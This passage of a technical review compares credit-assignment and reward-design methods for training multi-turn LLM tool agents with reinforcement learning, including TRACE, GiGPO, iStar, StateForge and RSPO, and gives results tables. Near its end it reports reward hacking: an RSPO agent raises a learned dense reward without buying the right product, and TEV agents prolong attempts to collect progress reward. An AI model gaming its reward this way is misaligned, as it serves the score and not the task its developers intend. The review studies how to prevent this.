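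Their main reward measures partial progress as the share of the required database changes that the agent got right, regardless of the steps it took. GRPO turns this reward into one advantage per attempt, and the researchers tested three ways of dividing that advantage among the turns. Suppose an attempt finds the customer, opens order 4412 and cancels it, and has an advantage of +0.71. The even version gives +0.71 to every call, as in ordinary GRPO. The progress-based version gives +0.71 to the cancellation and nothing to the two lookups. The random version gives +0.71 to one call chosen by chance.

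In each of five repetitions, Qwen3-14B attempted each of eight tasks six times, and every version trained on the same 48 attempts. The score below is the share of required changes made correctly on 19 other tasks.

| Training | Score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 36.7% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 0.484 | about 35% |
| Partial progress, spread evenly | 0.563 | 40.3% |
| Partial progress, on the turns that made it | 0.510 | 34.0% |
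| Partial progress, on random turns | 0.513 | not given |

Part of the partial-progress reward's advantage over the pass-or-fail reward comes from having more groups to learn from. About 90% of groups produced an update under the partial-progress reward, compared with 65% under pass-or-fail. The progress measure didn't need to be fine-grained, as rounding it to 0, 0.5 or 1 gave 0.560.

Concentrating the credit on the turns that made progress removed the benefit. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress happened in a single turn, so the lookups that made it possible received no credit.

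The random version is a control. Rewarding selected turns changes both which turns get credit and how many do. Moving the same credit to random turns keeps the number fixed but discards the information about where progress occurred. If that information were useful, the random version should have done worse. The random version ran in only four of the five repetitions, and in those it scored 0.014 higher than the progress version, with an uncertainty of about 0.08 either way. Zhou and colleagues conclude that concentrating credit causes the harm and that the choice of turns matters little.

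The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. Random placement gives every turn the same credit on average, so its updates are noisier than those from even spreading but average out to much the same direction. The two versions could therefore score alike for different reasons. Random placement could score poorly because an update based on 48 attempts is noisy, and progress-based placement because it never credits the lookups, which are necessary steps.

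A follow-up experiment with equal total credit supports this reading. In the retail test, even spreading also gave more credit in total because every turn got the full advantage, although a limit on the size of the update largely compensated for this. The follow-up used ToolACE-2-8B, a model specialized in tool use, on multi-turn BFCL tasks, with 20 repetitions. The table shows success relative to an even division of the same total credit.

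| Where the credit went | Difference in success |
|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 points |
| About three turns where the checker saw progress | −1.7 points |
| About three random turns | −0.3 points |
| Every tool call | +1.0 points |
| The full advantage at every turn (a larger total) | +3.3 points |

Putting the whole reward on one turn was clearly harmful. Placing it on three random turns worked about as well as an even division, as one would expect if random placement mainly adds noise and using three turns adds less noise than using one.

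A smaller experiment on BFCL, repeated five times, gave each turn credit in proportion to the progress still to come, so lookups before a database change also earned credit. This method scored 2.5 points higher than dividing the same total evenly among the turns, but the uncertainty was larger than the difference.

All these comparisons stop after one update because the versions then differ, and each would learn from its own attempts. Further training would mix the effect of dividing credit differently with the effect of learning from different experience. But the first update may not predict the result of a full training run. The pass-or-fail reward lowered the retail score here, whereas Tan and colleagues' full run with an outcome reward added almost nine points to Qwen3-8B's success on retail tasks. The differences after one update are also small and hard to measure. When the researchers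 retested four of the models trained with even credit, their average score changed by 0.07, more than the 0.053 difference between even and concentrated credit. They therefore compared versions only within the same test session, where the progress-based version scored below the even-credit version in all five repetitions.

### TRACE: measuring how close the agent is to the answer

If a database changes only once, the trainer can't use it to judge whether a lookup was useful. For agents that search the web, *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a language model can predict the correct answer from the record so far, which should improve when a search turns up useful evidence.

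For each question, the method works like this:

1. The agent makes eight attempts, and GRPO computes the usual advantage from whether the final answer is correct.
2. The trainer cuts each attempt after every tool call (a search, opening a page, or finding a phrase on it).
3. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the record up to each cut. The trainer doesn't ask it for an opinion, but records the log-probability it assigns to each token of the correct answer, and averages these.
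4. The trainer converts the average into a gap, the distance still to go, and rewards each call according to how much it narrows the gap.
5. It adds a fifth of this turn credit to the outcome advantage.

With ℓₖ for the average log-probability after k calls, the gap and the credit for call k are

dₖ = 0.1 − ℓₖ

δₖ = log( dₖ₋₁ / dₖ )

A call that halves the gap receives a reward of log 2, about 0.69, wherever it comes in the attempt. Rewarding the plain change in log-probability would give the same 0.1 for reducing the gap from 5.1 to 5.0 as for reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the second reduction halves the gap.

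A search often only lists the page that contains the answer, and the probability jumps when the agent opens it. The trainer therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, weighted 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Here is an invented attempt with three calls:

| Call | Probability per answer token afterwards | Gap | Credit | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.7% | 5.0 | – | – |
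| Search that finds nothing useful | 0.7% | 5.0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Search that lists the right page | 9% | 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| Open that page | 90% | 0.2 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

The one-step credits add up to 3.22, the log of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so padding the run with extra searches doesn't increase the total. Look-ahead credit lacks that guarantee, and in this example the useless search gets 0.89 because good calls followed it. The last few calls also get an extra share of the outcome advantage, which the table leaves out.

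The credits can also locate a mistake. In one failed attempt, the agent was looking for the name of an activity in posts about youth trips, and the record already pointed to the right answer, "Leap of Faith". The agent then searched a page for a phrase it had come up with itself, found a match and eventually gave that phrase as the answer. That search received a credit of −4.83, while the three useful calls before it each received between +0.13 and +1.49.

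Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models without demonstrations, using synthetic questions that require evidence from at least two documents. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents. The last two columns show the average score across BrowseComp-Plus and three tests on the open web.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion | BrowseComp-Plus, 30 billion | Four tests, 4 billion | Four tests, 30 billion |
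|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 30.0 | 36.4 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

Training with the outcome reward alone raised the smaller model's BrowseComp-Plus score by 22.8 points, and adding the turn credit raised it by another 5.6, for a total of 28.4. The controlled runs differ only in how they construct the update, and the turn credit improved both models' scores on all four tests. Each result appears to come from a single training run.

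The score depended on how the credit was calculated and weighted. With plain changes in log-probability, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 32.4. Removing the credit for narrowing the gap brought it back to 30.0, and the longest look-ahead tested lowered it to 28.9. Too much weight on the turn credit also hurt, so it works as a supplement to the outcome reward, not a replacement.

Part of the gain may come from learning from more attempts. Unlike plain GRPO, TRACE still updates the agent when all eight attempts at a question fail, because the calls in those attempts earn different credits. An agent that solves 7% of its training questions would fail all eight attempts about 56% of the time.

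### Redistributing a signal and adding one

Selecting turns for credit helped in web search and hurt in retail, but the two experiments used different information. The retail experiment only redistributed the existing outcome reward, using database changes to judge each turn, and looking something up doesn't change the database. TRACE adds information that the outcome reward doesn't contain by measuring how much each tool result reveals about the answer, so a search can score well without changing anything.

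The concentrated versions in the retail experiment also differ from TRACE because they removed the outcome advantage from most turns. TRACE keeps it on every turn and adds to it, so no necessary step loses its credit. Zhou and colleagues expect an added signal to help if it reaches steps that the success check doesn't detect. In their simulation with a known set of necessary steps, concentrated credit did better than even credit only when the checker could separately confirm about four fifths of those steps. The retail check confirms one step out of five to eight.

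TRACE's published ablations don't include a random-turn control, which would shuffle its credits among the turns of each attempt. If the score stayed at 35.6 with shuffled credits, the gain would come from the extra updates and not from identifying useful calls.

TRACE needs the correct answer during training but no reference actions, so two agents that find the same evidence by different routes can earn the same credit. This is an advantage over matching reference actions, but Tao and colleagues restrict their claim to short, known answers and doubt that the method would apply directly to something like a long software patch. In the retail tasks, the natural counterpart of the answer would be the correct database-changing call, so the method would again require a reference action for the most important step.

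Even with short answers, probability is an imperfect measure of progress. Some training questions ask for a count, and the answer is "1" or "2". A model can assign a high probability to "2" without having seen any of the evidence. Zhang notes more generally that a rise in predictability isn't the same as a causal contribution, and recommends checking such measures against real continuations of the attempt.

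### GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same state

A more direct way to judge an action is to compare it with other actions taken in the same situation. Trying several continuations from every turn would take a lot of compute. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) noticed that attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. Their method, GiGPO, finds these repeated states once the attempts are finished and compares what followed each action, without running extra attempts.

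They illustrate it with WebShop, a simulated online shop. One agent opens the second product in a list, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it. Another agent clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. Both started from the same results page, and the first agent visited it twice, so there are three actions from that page to compare.

Suppose that success is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Opening the first product leads to a purchase one step later, for a return of 0.9. Opening the second leads to it three steps later, for 0.9³, or about 0.73. Clicking to the next page returns 0. The average is 0.54. *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO in some of its experiments, gives the combined advantage as

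A = A_episode + ω · A_step

where ω sets the weight of the step comparison. With ω = 1, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the numbers are:

| Action on the results page | Whole attempt | Same-page comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first product | +0.50 | +0.36 | +0.86 |
| Open the second product, then return | +0.50 | +0.19 | +0.69 |
| Go to the next page | −0.50 | −0.54 | −1.04 |

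GRPO would give the first two actions the same credit. GiGPO gives more credit to the one that led to success sooner, and it doesn't require a record of what a person would have clicked. Choosing the wrong product still gets a positive advantage here because the agent recovered from it.

The comparison is fair only if the situations are the same. In this example, the page was identical on both visits, but by the second visit the agent already knew that the second product was wrong, which may have helped it choose the first. Zhang proves that restoring the complete state before each alternative gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between two actions, provided the rest of the procedure is also the same. Matching recorded states afterwards requires further assumptions, including that nothing else affected both the choice and the result.

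GiGPO also depends on states recurring. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and more than 9% in WebShop. Agents in these environments often revisit the same room or page. In open-ended search, two agents that phrase their searches differently rarely see the same results, and in the TRACE experiments GiGPO scored below GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus with both models (27.7 against 30.0, and 33.0 against 36.4). Service conversations would present the same difficulty, since customers phrase their replies differently.

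### iStar: learning which steps separate success from failure

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid the need for repeated states by training a second language model to score steps. Their method, iStar, pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task. It then trains the second model to make the better attempt more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the agent's current policy. The reward for an action is

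r(h, a) = β · log( q(a | h) / π_old(a | h) )

where q is the second model's probability for the action, π_old is the agent's probability before the update, and β is a scaling factor. An action that the second model considers twice as likely as the agent does earns 0.69β.

Nobody labels the individual steps, so the second model learns only from the difference between the summed rewards of the two attempts. Suppose the shop attempts that cancelled order 4412 and order 4421 have the same first two turns, word for word. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the rewards for those turns, so the second model learns from this pair only about the order cancellation. Real attempts rarely overlap this much, so the model needs many pairs to separate useful steps from incidental ones.

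As in GiGPO, the trainer adds a step-level advantage to the ordinary advantage. The next table gives success rates for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, averaged over three training runs. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. RLOO is similar to GRPO but compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts.

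| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| RLOO, outcome reward | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The learned rewards improved on RLOO by nine points in WebShop and five in the puzzle. Their lead over GiGPO in WebShop is small compared with the variation between runs. These figures are the best validation scores reached during training, which tends to overstate the performance of every method in the table.

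In a single run on WebShop, adding iStar's step rewards to the outcome reward before computing one advantage gave 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for two separate advantages. Scoring individual tokens instead of whole steps gave 82.0%. Tan and colleagues had found that attaching a judge's scores to individual turns made training unstable. Turn-level credit may have done better here because iStar scores each step relative to other steps in the group and keeps the outcome advantage on every turn.

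iStar can also work without a program that checks success. In SOTOPIA, where two language models act out social situations, GPT-4o graded how well the agent reached its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On hard situations, iStar raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

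Like the calibrated rewards in the airline experiment, iStar can reward a habit that accompanies success without causing it. But iStar pairs attempts at the same task, so it at least avoids comparing easy tasks with hard ones.

### Does training improve single actions?

All these methods are meant to reward good individual actions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, checked whether agents trained with an outcome reward choose better actions at all. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, then put the trained and untrained models in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each.

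The researchers used two tasks in which a program can score a single action. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes, and the researchers can calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes and revises code over several turns, and each version's score is the share of tests it passes.

| Situations | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
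| Sampled from both models' attempts | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Just after an error that the researchers inserted | 65.7% | 67.3% |

The figures show how often the trained model's actions were better on average than the untrained model's. In ordinary situations, the trained model did no better and perhaps slightly worse. After an error, it usually did better. It also finished more tasks from those error states (51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake, and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT). During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

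Step scores can fall without the agent's behavior becoming less useful. For example, an agent might submit incomplete code to see which tests fail, which scores badly on that turn but helps on the next. The exact values in FrozenLake assume perfect play afterwards, so they can undervalue a cautious move that suits an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Still, the trained agent depended more on having time to recover. The next table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit. BudgetMix, the researchers' own remedy, varies the turn limit during training and tells the agent how many turns remain.

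| Task | Turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | A quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake | All | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | A quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT | All | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | A quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL | All | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |

With few turns, ordinary training didn't help on any of these tasks. BudgetMix improved the results without adding rewards for individual steps, because an agent that may run out of turns can't rely on correcting its mistakes later.

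Better credit assignment helped only in environments that suited it. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO raised the same model's score to 38.4% on FrozenLake, a small grid where attempts keep returning to the same squares. On BFCL, it reached 3.4%, about the same as GRPO.

The result also suggests that the two kinds of reward could complement each other, because offline matching trains first choices and an outcome reward in live training seems mainly to teach recovery. For a shop agent, an incorrect search wastes a turn, but cancelling the wrong order may be impossible to undo, so recovery is a poor substitute for choosing the right action the first time. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about financial and database operations.

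### Long attempts can count too much

A trainer has to decide how much each attempt counts before deciding which turns deserve credit. Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* that common software can set this weight by accident. Many trainers make each turn a separate training example to keep the text short, so a long attempt supplies more examples than a short one.

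In one ALFWorld task, an agent succeeded in one attempt after 14 turns and failed in another at the 50-turn limit. The failed attempt supplied 50 of the 64 examples, or 78%, and about 80% of the tokens. This can distort training. If the software averages rewards over examples, the failure lowers the group average more than it should. If it averages the update over tokens, the failure also has more influence on the weights.

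To see how the two effects interact, suppose one attempt succeeds in one turn and another fails in three turns of equal length. The true average reward is 0.5, but the average over the four turns is 0.25. The table shows each attempt's advantage, before division by the standard deviation, multiplied by its share of the update. The last two columns give success rates in ALFWorld for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

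| Correction | Push from the success | Push from the failure | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.19 | −0.19 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Average reward only | +0.13 | −0.38 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Share of the update only | +0.38 | −0.13 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | +0.25 | −0.25 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Without any correction, the two errors partly offset each other, because the successful attempt gets a larger advantage but a smaller share of the update. When only the average is corrected, the long failed attempt dominates the update, which may be why that version did worst. Correcting both errors treats the attempts equally and gave the best final results.

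The main experiments used one training run each. In two further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, both corrections together raised average success from 70.3% to 86.3%. In WebShop, where failures aren't consistently longer than successes, the corrections raised success from 65.6% to 70.3% for the smaller model but lowered it from 64.8% to 57.0% for the larger one.

These corrections use no information about individual turns, yet in the main ALFWorld runs they added seven to nine points, as much as some methods for dividing credit. They can also be combined with such methods. In ALFWorld, the larger model reached 88.3% with GiGPO alone and 89.8% with GiGPO and both corrections.

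## Tool environments that combine both rewards or compare final states

Like the airline tasks, many simulated tool environments come with both reference calls and a target database, so their designers can reward an agent for matching the calls, for reaching the target database, or for a mixture of the two. Three recent methods for training tool-using agents use quite different mixtures.

### Exact matching where only one call is right

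*Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for tool use and programming. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on whole tasks, rewarding it only when it succeeded and used the correct format. Successes were rare, so they also trained it on single steps, but only for tasks whose correct sequence of calls is "deterministic and known". In each step, the model is given the task and the earlier calls and generates the next call. It receives a reward of 1 only if the tool name and all parameters and values match the recorded call.

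If only one call is correct at a given step, matching the recording is the same as acting correctly, so the main objection to matching no longer applies. The last step of the shop example nearly meets this condition, because the customer has confirmed the order number and the reason, leaving the agent little to decide. The opening step does not, because an agent can reasonably start with either the customer or the order. The recipe's safety therefore depends on choosing tasks with a single correct sequence, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers established that a task had one.

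After reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 54.8% to 56.7% on the retail part of *τ-bench* and from 32.0% to 41.5% on the airline part, a gain of about five of the 50 airline tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 38.2% to 40.4%, then fell to 39.4% when the researchers merged the weights of models they had trained separately for tool use and programming. They report no run without the exact-match steps, so it is unknown how much those steps contributed.

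### Adding a matching score to the final state

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, use both kinds of evidence on every task. They had language models build 85 simulated environments containing 842 tools, and generate tasks with reference trajectories. The reward is

R = α · match + (1 − α) · state − γ · length

The match score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent's calls agree with the reference calls. The state score compares the final databases, and the last term penalizes long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ set how much each part counts.

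Xu and colleagues argue that neither matching reference actions nor comparing final states is enough on its own to judge whether an attempt was right. Matching can penalize harmless differences, such as requesting more search results than the reference did, so their pipeline marks the arguments whose values don't matter. State comparison can accept failed attempts. If a customer only asks when an order will arrive, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing passes.

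This is the only one of the three recipes whose developers tested the reward separately. They trained agents with α at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, keeping the length penalty fixed, and scored them on BFCL. The best result was 41.38% at α = 0.5, higher than with the state score alone or the match score alone.

The ablation apparently used Xu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model trained without fine-tuning, because that model's multi-turn score also rose to 41.38%, from 33.50%. According to *Klear-AgentForge*, BFCL judges multi-turn tasks by the final state of the system, so the gain from adding matching is not simply the result of a test that rewards matching. But the 41.38% is a peak during training, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the exact weight deserves little trust.

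### Grading changes to the database

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, leave the calls out of the reward. Their tasks are long, with an average of 69 tool calls. They run a reference sequence once, record which parts of the database it changed, and use those changes as the target. An agent then earns

goal score = M / (N + U)

N is the number of required changes, and M is the number the agent made correctly. U measures unwanted changes, and an unwanted new record counts once for each value it contains. The full reward is 0.9 times this score plus 0.1 times a score for correctly formatted calls.

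Suppose that cancelling an order changes two fields, its status and the recorded reason.

| Final state | M | U | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 4412 cancelled, right reason | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Order 4412 cancelled, wrong reason | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Orders 4412 and 4421 both cancelled | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only order 4421 cancelled | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference path and the two-call shortcut both end in the top row, so training doesn't discourage the shortcut. In the bottom two rows, M is zero, so U has no effect, and an agent that cancels the wrong order scores the same as one that does nothing. To close this gap, a developer would have to add a separate penalty for damage.

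Comparing final states also misses actions that have no net effect. One of the paper's hotel tasks asks the agent to remove an amenity from a hotel's listing and then restore it. An agent that skipped both calls would leave the listing in the same state. Fei and colleagues exclude tasks with no net change at all, but in the tasks they keep, a lookup affects the reward only if a later change depends on it. A matching score like the one in EnvFactory adds information in such cases.

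The table shows what reinforcement learning added to each fine-tuned model. For *τ²-bench*, it gives the average over the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

| Model | Test | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory, 4 billion | *τ²-bench* | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| EnvFactory, 8 billion | *τ²-bench* | 32.7% | 33.7% |
| StateForge, 4 billion | *τ²-bench* | 85.3% | 91.2% |
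| StateForge, 9 billion | *τ²-bench* | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| EnvFactory, 4 billion | BFCL multi-turn | 44.3% | 48.5% |
| EnvFactory, 8 billion | BFCL multi-turn | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| StateForge, 4 billion | BFCL multi-turn | 27.0% | 27.3% |
| StateForge, 9 billion | BFCL multi-turn | 26.6% | 26.8% |

These scores don't show which reward is better. The StateForge models started from a newer generation of Qwen, which already scored above 84% on *τ²-bench* without further training. The BFCL columns aren't comparable either. When Fei and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter EnvFactory model in their own BFCL set-up, it scored 10.75% instead of 49.0%.

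StateForge's clearest gain is on *τ²-bench*, where the 4-billion-parameter model improved mostly by solving about 12 more of the 114 retail tasks. The paper's ablations vary the source of the training data and the kinds of conversation used for fine-tuning, but none replaces the reward with an all-or-nothing state check or with call matching, so they don't measure the value of partial credit for state changes.

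### When a weighted sum ranks imitation above success

EnvFactory's formula adds matching to success, and any such reward raises the question of how much weight matching can have before it outweighs task success. To examine this, we can compare two attempts without the length penalty, using a state score of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Attempt | Match | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 0.7 |
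|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, but stays close to the reference | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Succeeds by another route | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

At 0.5 the success wins, and at 0.7 the failure wins. In general, write m_f for the match score of the failed attempt and m_s for that of the successful one. The failure gets the higher reward when

α · m_f > α · m_s + (1 − α)

which rearranges to

α > 1 / (1 + m_f − m_s)

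For the attempts in the table, the gap in match scores is 0.7 and the threshold is 1 / 1.7, or about 0.59. The gap can't exceed 1, so no failed attempt can outscore a successful one when α is 0.5 or below. The best weight in the EnvFactory ablation was also the largest one that guarantees this, but the ablation tested only five values, so this may be a coincidence.

Other terms in the reward can break the guarantee. At α = 0.5, the success in the table leads by only 0.15, so it scores lower if the length penalty for its extra calls exceeds 0.15. StateForge has a mild version of the same problem. An attempt that makes 19 of 20 required changes in perfect format receives 0.955, while a complete success with a format score of zero receives 0.90.

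Training raises the average reward, so a combined reward can favor a policy that succeeds less often, even if it ranks every success above every failure. I think this matters more than the ranking of single attempts. Suppose policy A follows the reference closely. It succeeds 60% of the time with a match score of 1, and otherwise fails with a match score of 0.9. Policy B takes a different route and always succeeds, with a match score of 0.2. At α = 0.5, every success gets a higher reward than every failure, but policy A averages 0.78 and policy B averages 0.60.

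The general condition follows in the same way. Training favors the policy with the higher average match when

α · (difference in average match) > (1 − α) · (difference in success rate)

Policy A's average match score is 0.96, which is 0.76 higher than the other policy's, but its success rate is 0.4 lower. Training favors policy A whenever α is above about 0.34. No positive α ensures that training favors the more successful policy in every pair, because the difference in success rates can be arbitrarily small.

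### Paying for the path only after success

A gated reward avoids the reversal between single attempts. With S for success (1 or 0), q for the quality of the path (from 0 to 1) and β for the size of the bonus, a simple version is

R = S · (1 + β · q)

Every failure earns 0 and every success earns at least 1, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.5, policy A averages 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.90, and policy B averages 1.10, so training now favors policy B, which always succeeds. Even with the gate, a higher match score can outweigh a lower success rate, but at β = 0.5 training can't favor a policy that succeeds less than two thirds as often as the alternative. Within a group of successes, an unusual route still earns less than a copy of the reference and can get a negative advantage.

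*Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate of this kind on models that answer mathematical and factual questions with a search engine and a code interpreter. A badly formatted response earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0. An answer that earns credit also gets a bonus for the quality of its path. A model trained to prefer repaired solutions to the flawed originals scores that quality, so the bonus doesn't depend on matching a reference. The gate is loose for text answers, which earn credit if they share at least one word with the correct answer.

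Removing the path bonus lowered the average score on four tests from 34.95 to 28.97. About five of those six points come from one test of 30 competition problems, on which the full method solved seven and the reduced version solved one. The reduced version's four scores are also identical to those of a baseline elsewhere in the paper, so the full and reduced runs may differ in more than the bonus.

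Gating the bonus on success has a drawback on hard tasks. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they all earn zero, however far some of them got, and GRPO makes no update. If only one succeeds, the bonus has no effect, because that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its path was excellent or poor. The bonus can affect training only when at least two attempts succeed, which happens in about 1% of groups of eight at a 2% success rate.

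Some risk of reversal is worth accepting early in training because a weighted sum would still rank the failures in the other groups. Another option is to raise the success rate first, for example by training on matching before switching to the outcome reward, as Deng and colleagues did in mathematics.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of bonus that can guide an agent without changing which policy is best. Choose any function Φ (phi) that gives each situation s a number, called its potential. For moving from one situation to the next, pay the agent

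γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where γ is now the discount factor for future rewards. Their theorem is that adding this bonus to any reward leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was. They also proved a converse: for any bonus on state changes that lacks this form, there are environments and rewards in which it makes a worse policy the best-paid one.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting, at γ = 1. Over an attempt with T turns, the bonuses add up to

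(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In tasks that end, the potential of the final situation must be zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). All attempts at a task start from the same situation, so the bonus changes every policy's average reward by the same amount and can't alter their order.

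In the shop example, let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has found the customer, 0.6 once it has opened order 4412, and 0 at the end. The agent receives +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6 on the reference path, and +0.6 and −0.6 on the shortcut. Both total zero, so only the result distinguishes these paths from the wrong cancellation.

A plain matching bonus adds reward for each match and never subtracts it later, so it raises the rewards of different policies by different amounts. Under position-by-position matching with a bonus of 0.3 per match, the reference path gains 0.9 and the shortcut gains nothing. If the trainer adds the whole match score to the outcome reward, policy A averages 1.56 and policy B averages 1.20, even though policy A fails 40% of the time. Subtracting all the matching points at the end would restore the guarantee, with the number of matches so far as the potential.

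For GRPO with one advantage per attempt, that repair would also remove the benefit. Every attempt in the group would receive the same total bonus, which disappears when the trainer subtracts the group's average, so eight failures would tie again. The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find it sooner. An algorithm can benefit from such a bonus only if it uses the rewards turn by turn.

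### TEV: keeping the progress bonus

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the guarantee to rank failed attempts. They train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a clean sales database from six months of damaged files. Their program generates the correct data first and then damages it, so it can check every stage of the repair. The potential Φ is a weighted sum of the completed stages, and a stage gets no more credit than its least complete prerequisite.

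The trainer pays for each change in potential but doesn't take the total back at the end. Over a whole attempt, the reward comes to

R = S + 0.25 · Φ(final files)

A successful attempt earns 1.25, and a failed one earns at most 0.25. Two agents that produce the same files by different routes earn the same progress bonus, so the bonus doesn't require a reference trajectory. All eight attempts in one group at building the sales database failed. Two agents submitted incomplete work, five reached the limit on text length, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. An outcome reward alone would have given all eight attempts zero, but the progress bonus distinguished between them.

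Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that never succeeds can still have a higher average reward than one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that never succeeds but always reaches a potential of 0.6 averages 0.15, while one that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125.

They compared several rewards on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test has 18 tasks, judging from its scores. The "average score" column includes partial credit, and the next column counts tasks the agent fully solved at least once in five attempts.

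| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 1 | – |
| Success only | 0.25 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Success, plus current progress at every turn | 0.29 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Success, plus changes in progress, all turns normalized together | 0.28 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Success, plus changes in progress, normalized by turn | 0.29 | 2 | 9.0 |

Training with the outcome reward alone produced no measurable improvement, while every version with progress rewards raised the average score. The evidence that progress rewards help the model finish more tasks is much weaker, since the best version solved only one additional task. The test also gives partial credit for something close to what the progress bonus rewards.

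In the third row, the rewards don't cancel, so an agent at a potential of 0.8 receives another 0.8 for every turn it stays there, even if it does nothing useful. Agents trained this way produced longer attempts and more often ran out of room before submitting. Rewarding only changes in progress removes the incentive to prolong an attempt.

Larger models also improved after training with the full method. A 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 9% to 14% on 22 tasks from Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. Those gains include the effect of the new tasks, and the paper gives no scores for a model of that size trained on success alone.

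### RSPO: exploring with one reward and learning from another

The dense reward can also stay out of the final agent's updates altogether. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use it only to find attempts worth learning from:

1. They copy the agent and train the copy for three steps on the dense reward.
2. The copy attempts some tasks, and the trainer replaces the dense rewards on those attempts with outcome rewards.
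3. The original agent trains for three steps on outcome rewards. Seven eighths of its data are its own attempts, and one eighth are the copy's highest-scoring ones.
4. The cycle starts again from the updated agent.

The dense reward comes from a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to score each step so that the scores add up to the attempt's final reward. It uses no reference actions, though the procedure would also work with a reward for matching them.

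When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with the dense reward alone, its success rate rose and then fell, while the average dense reward kept climbing. The agent had learned to raise its score from the scoring model instead of buying the right product. The exchange of rewards prevents the final agent from being rewarded for this, since a copied attempt that fails the task gets a low outcome reward.

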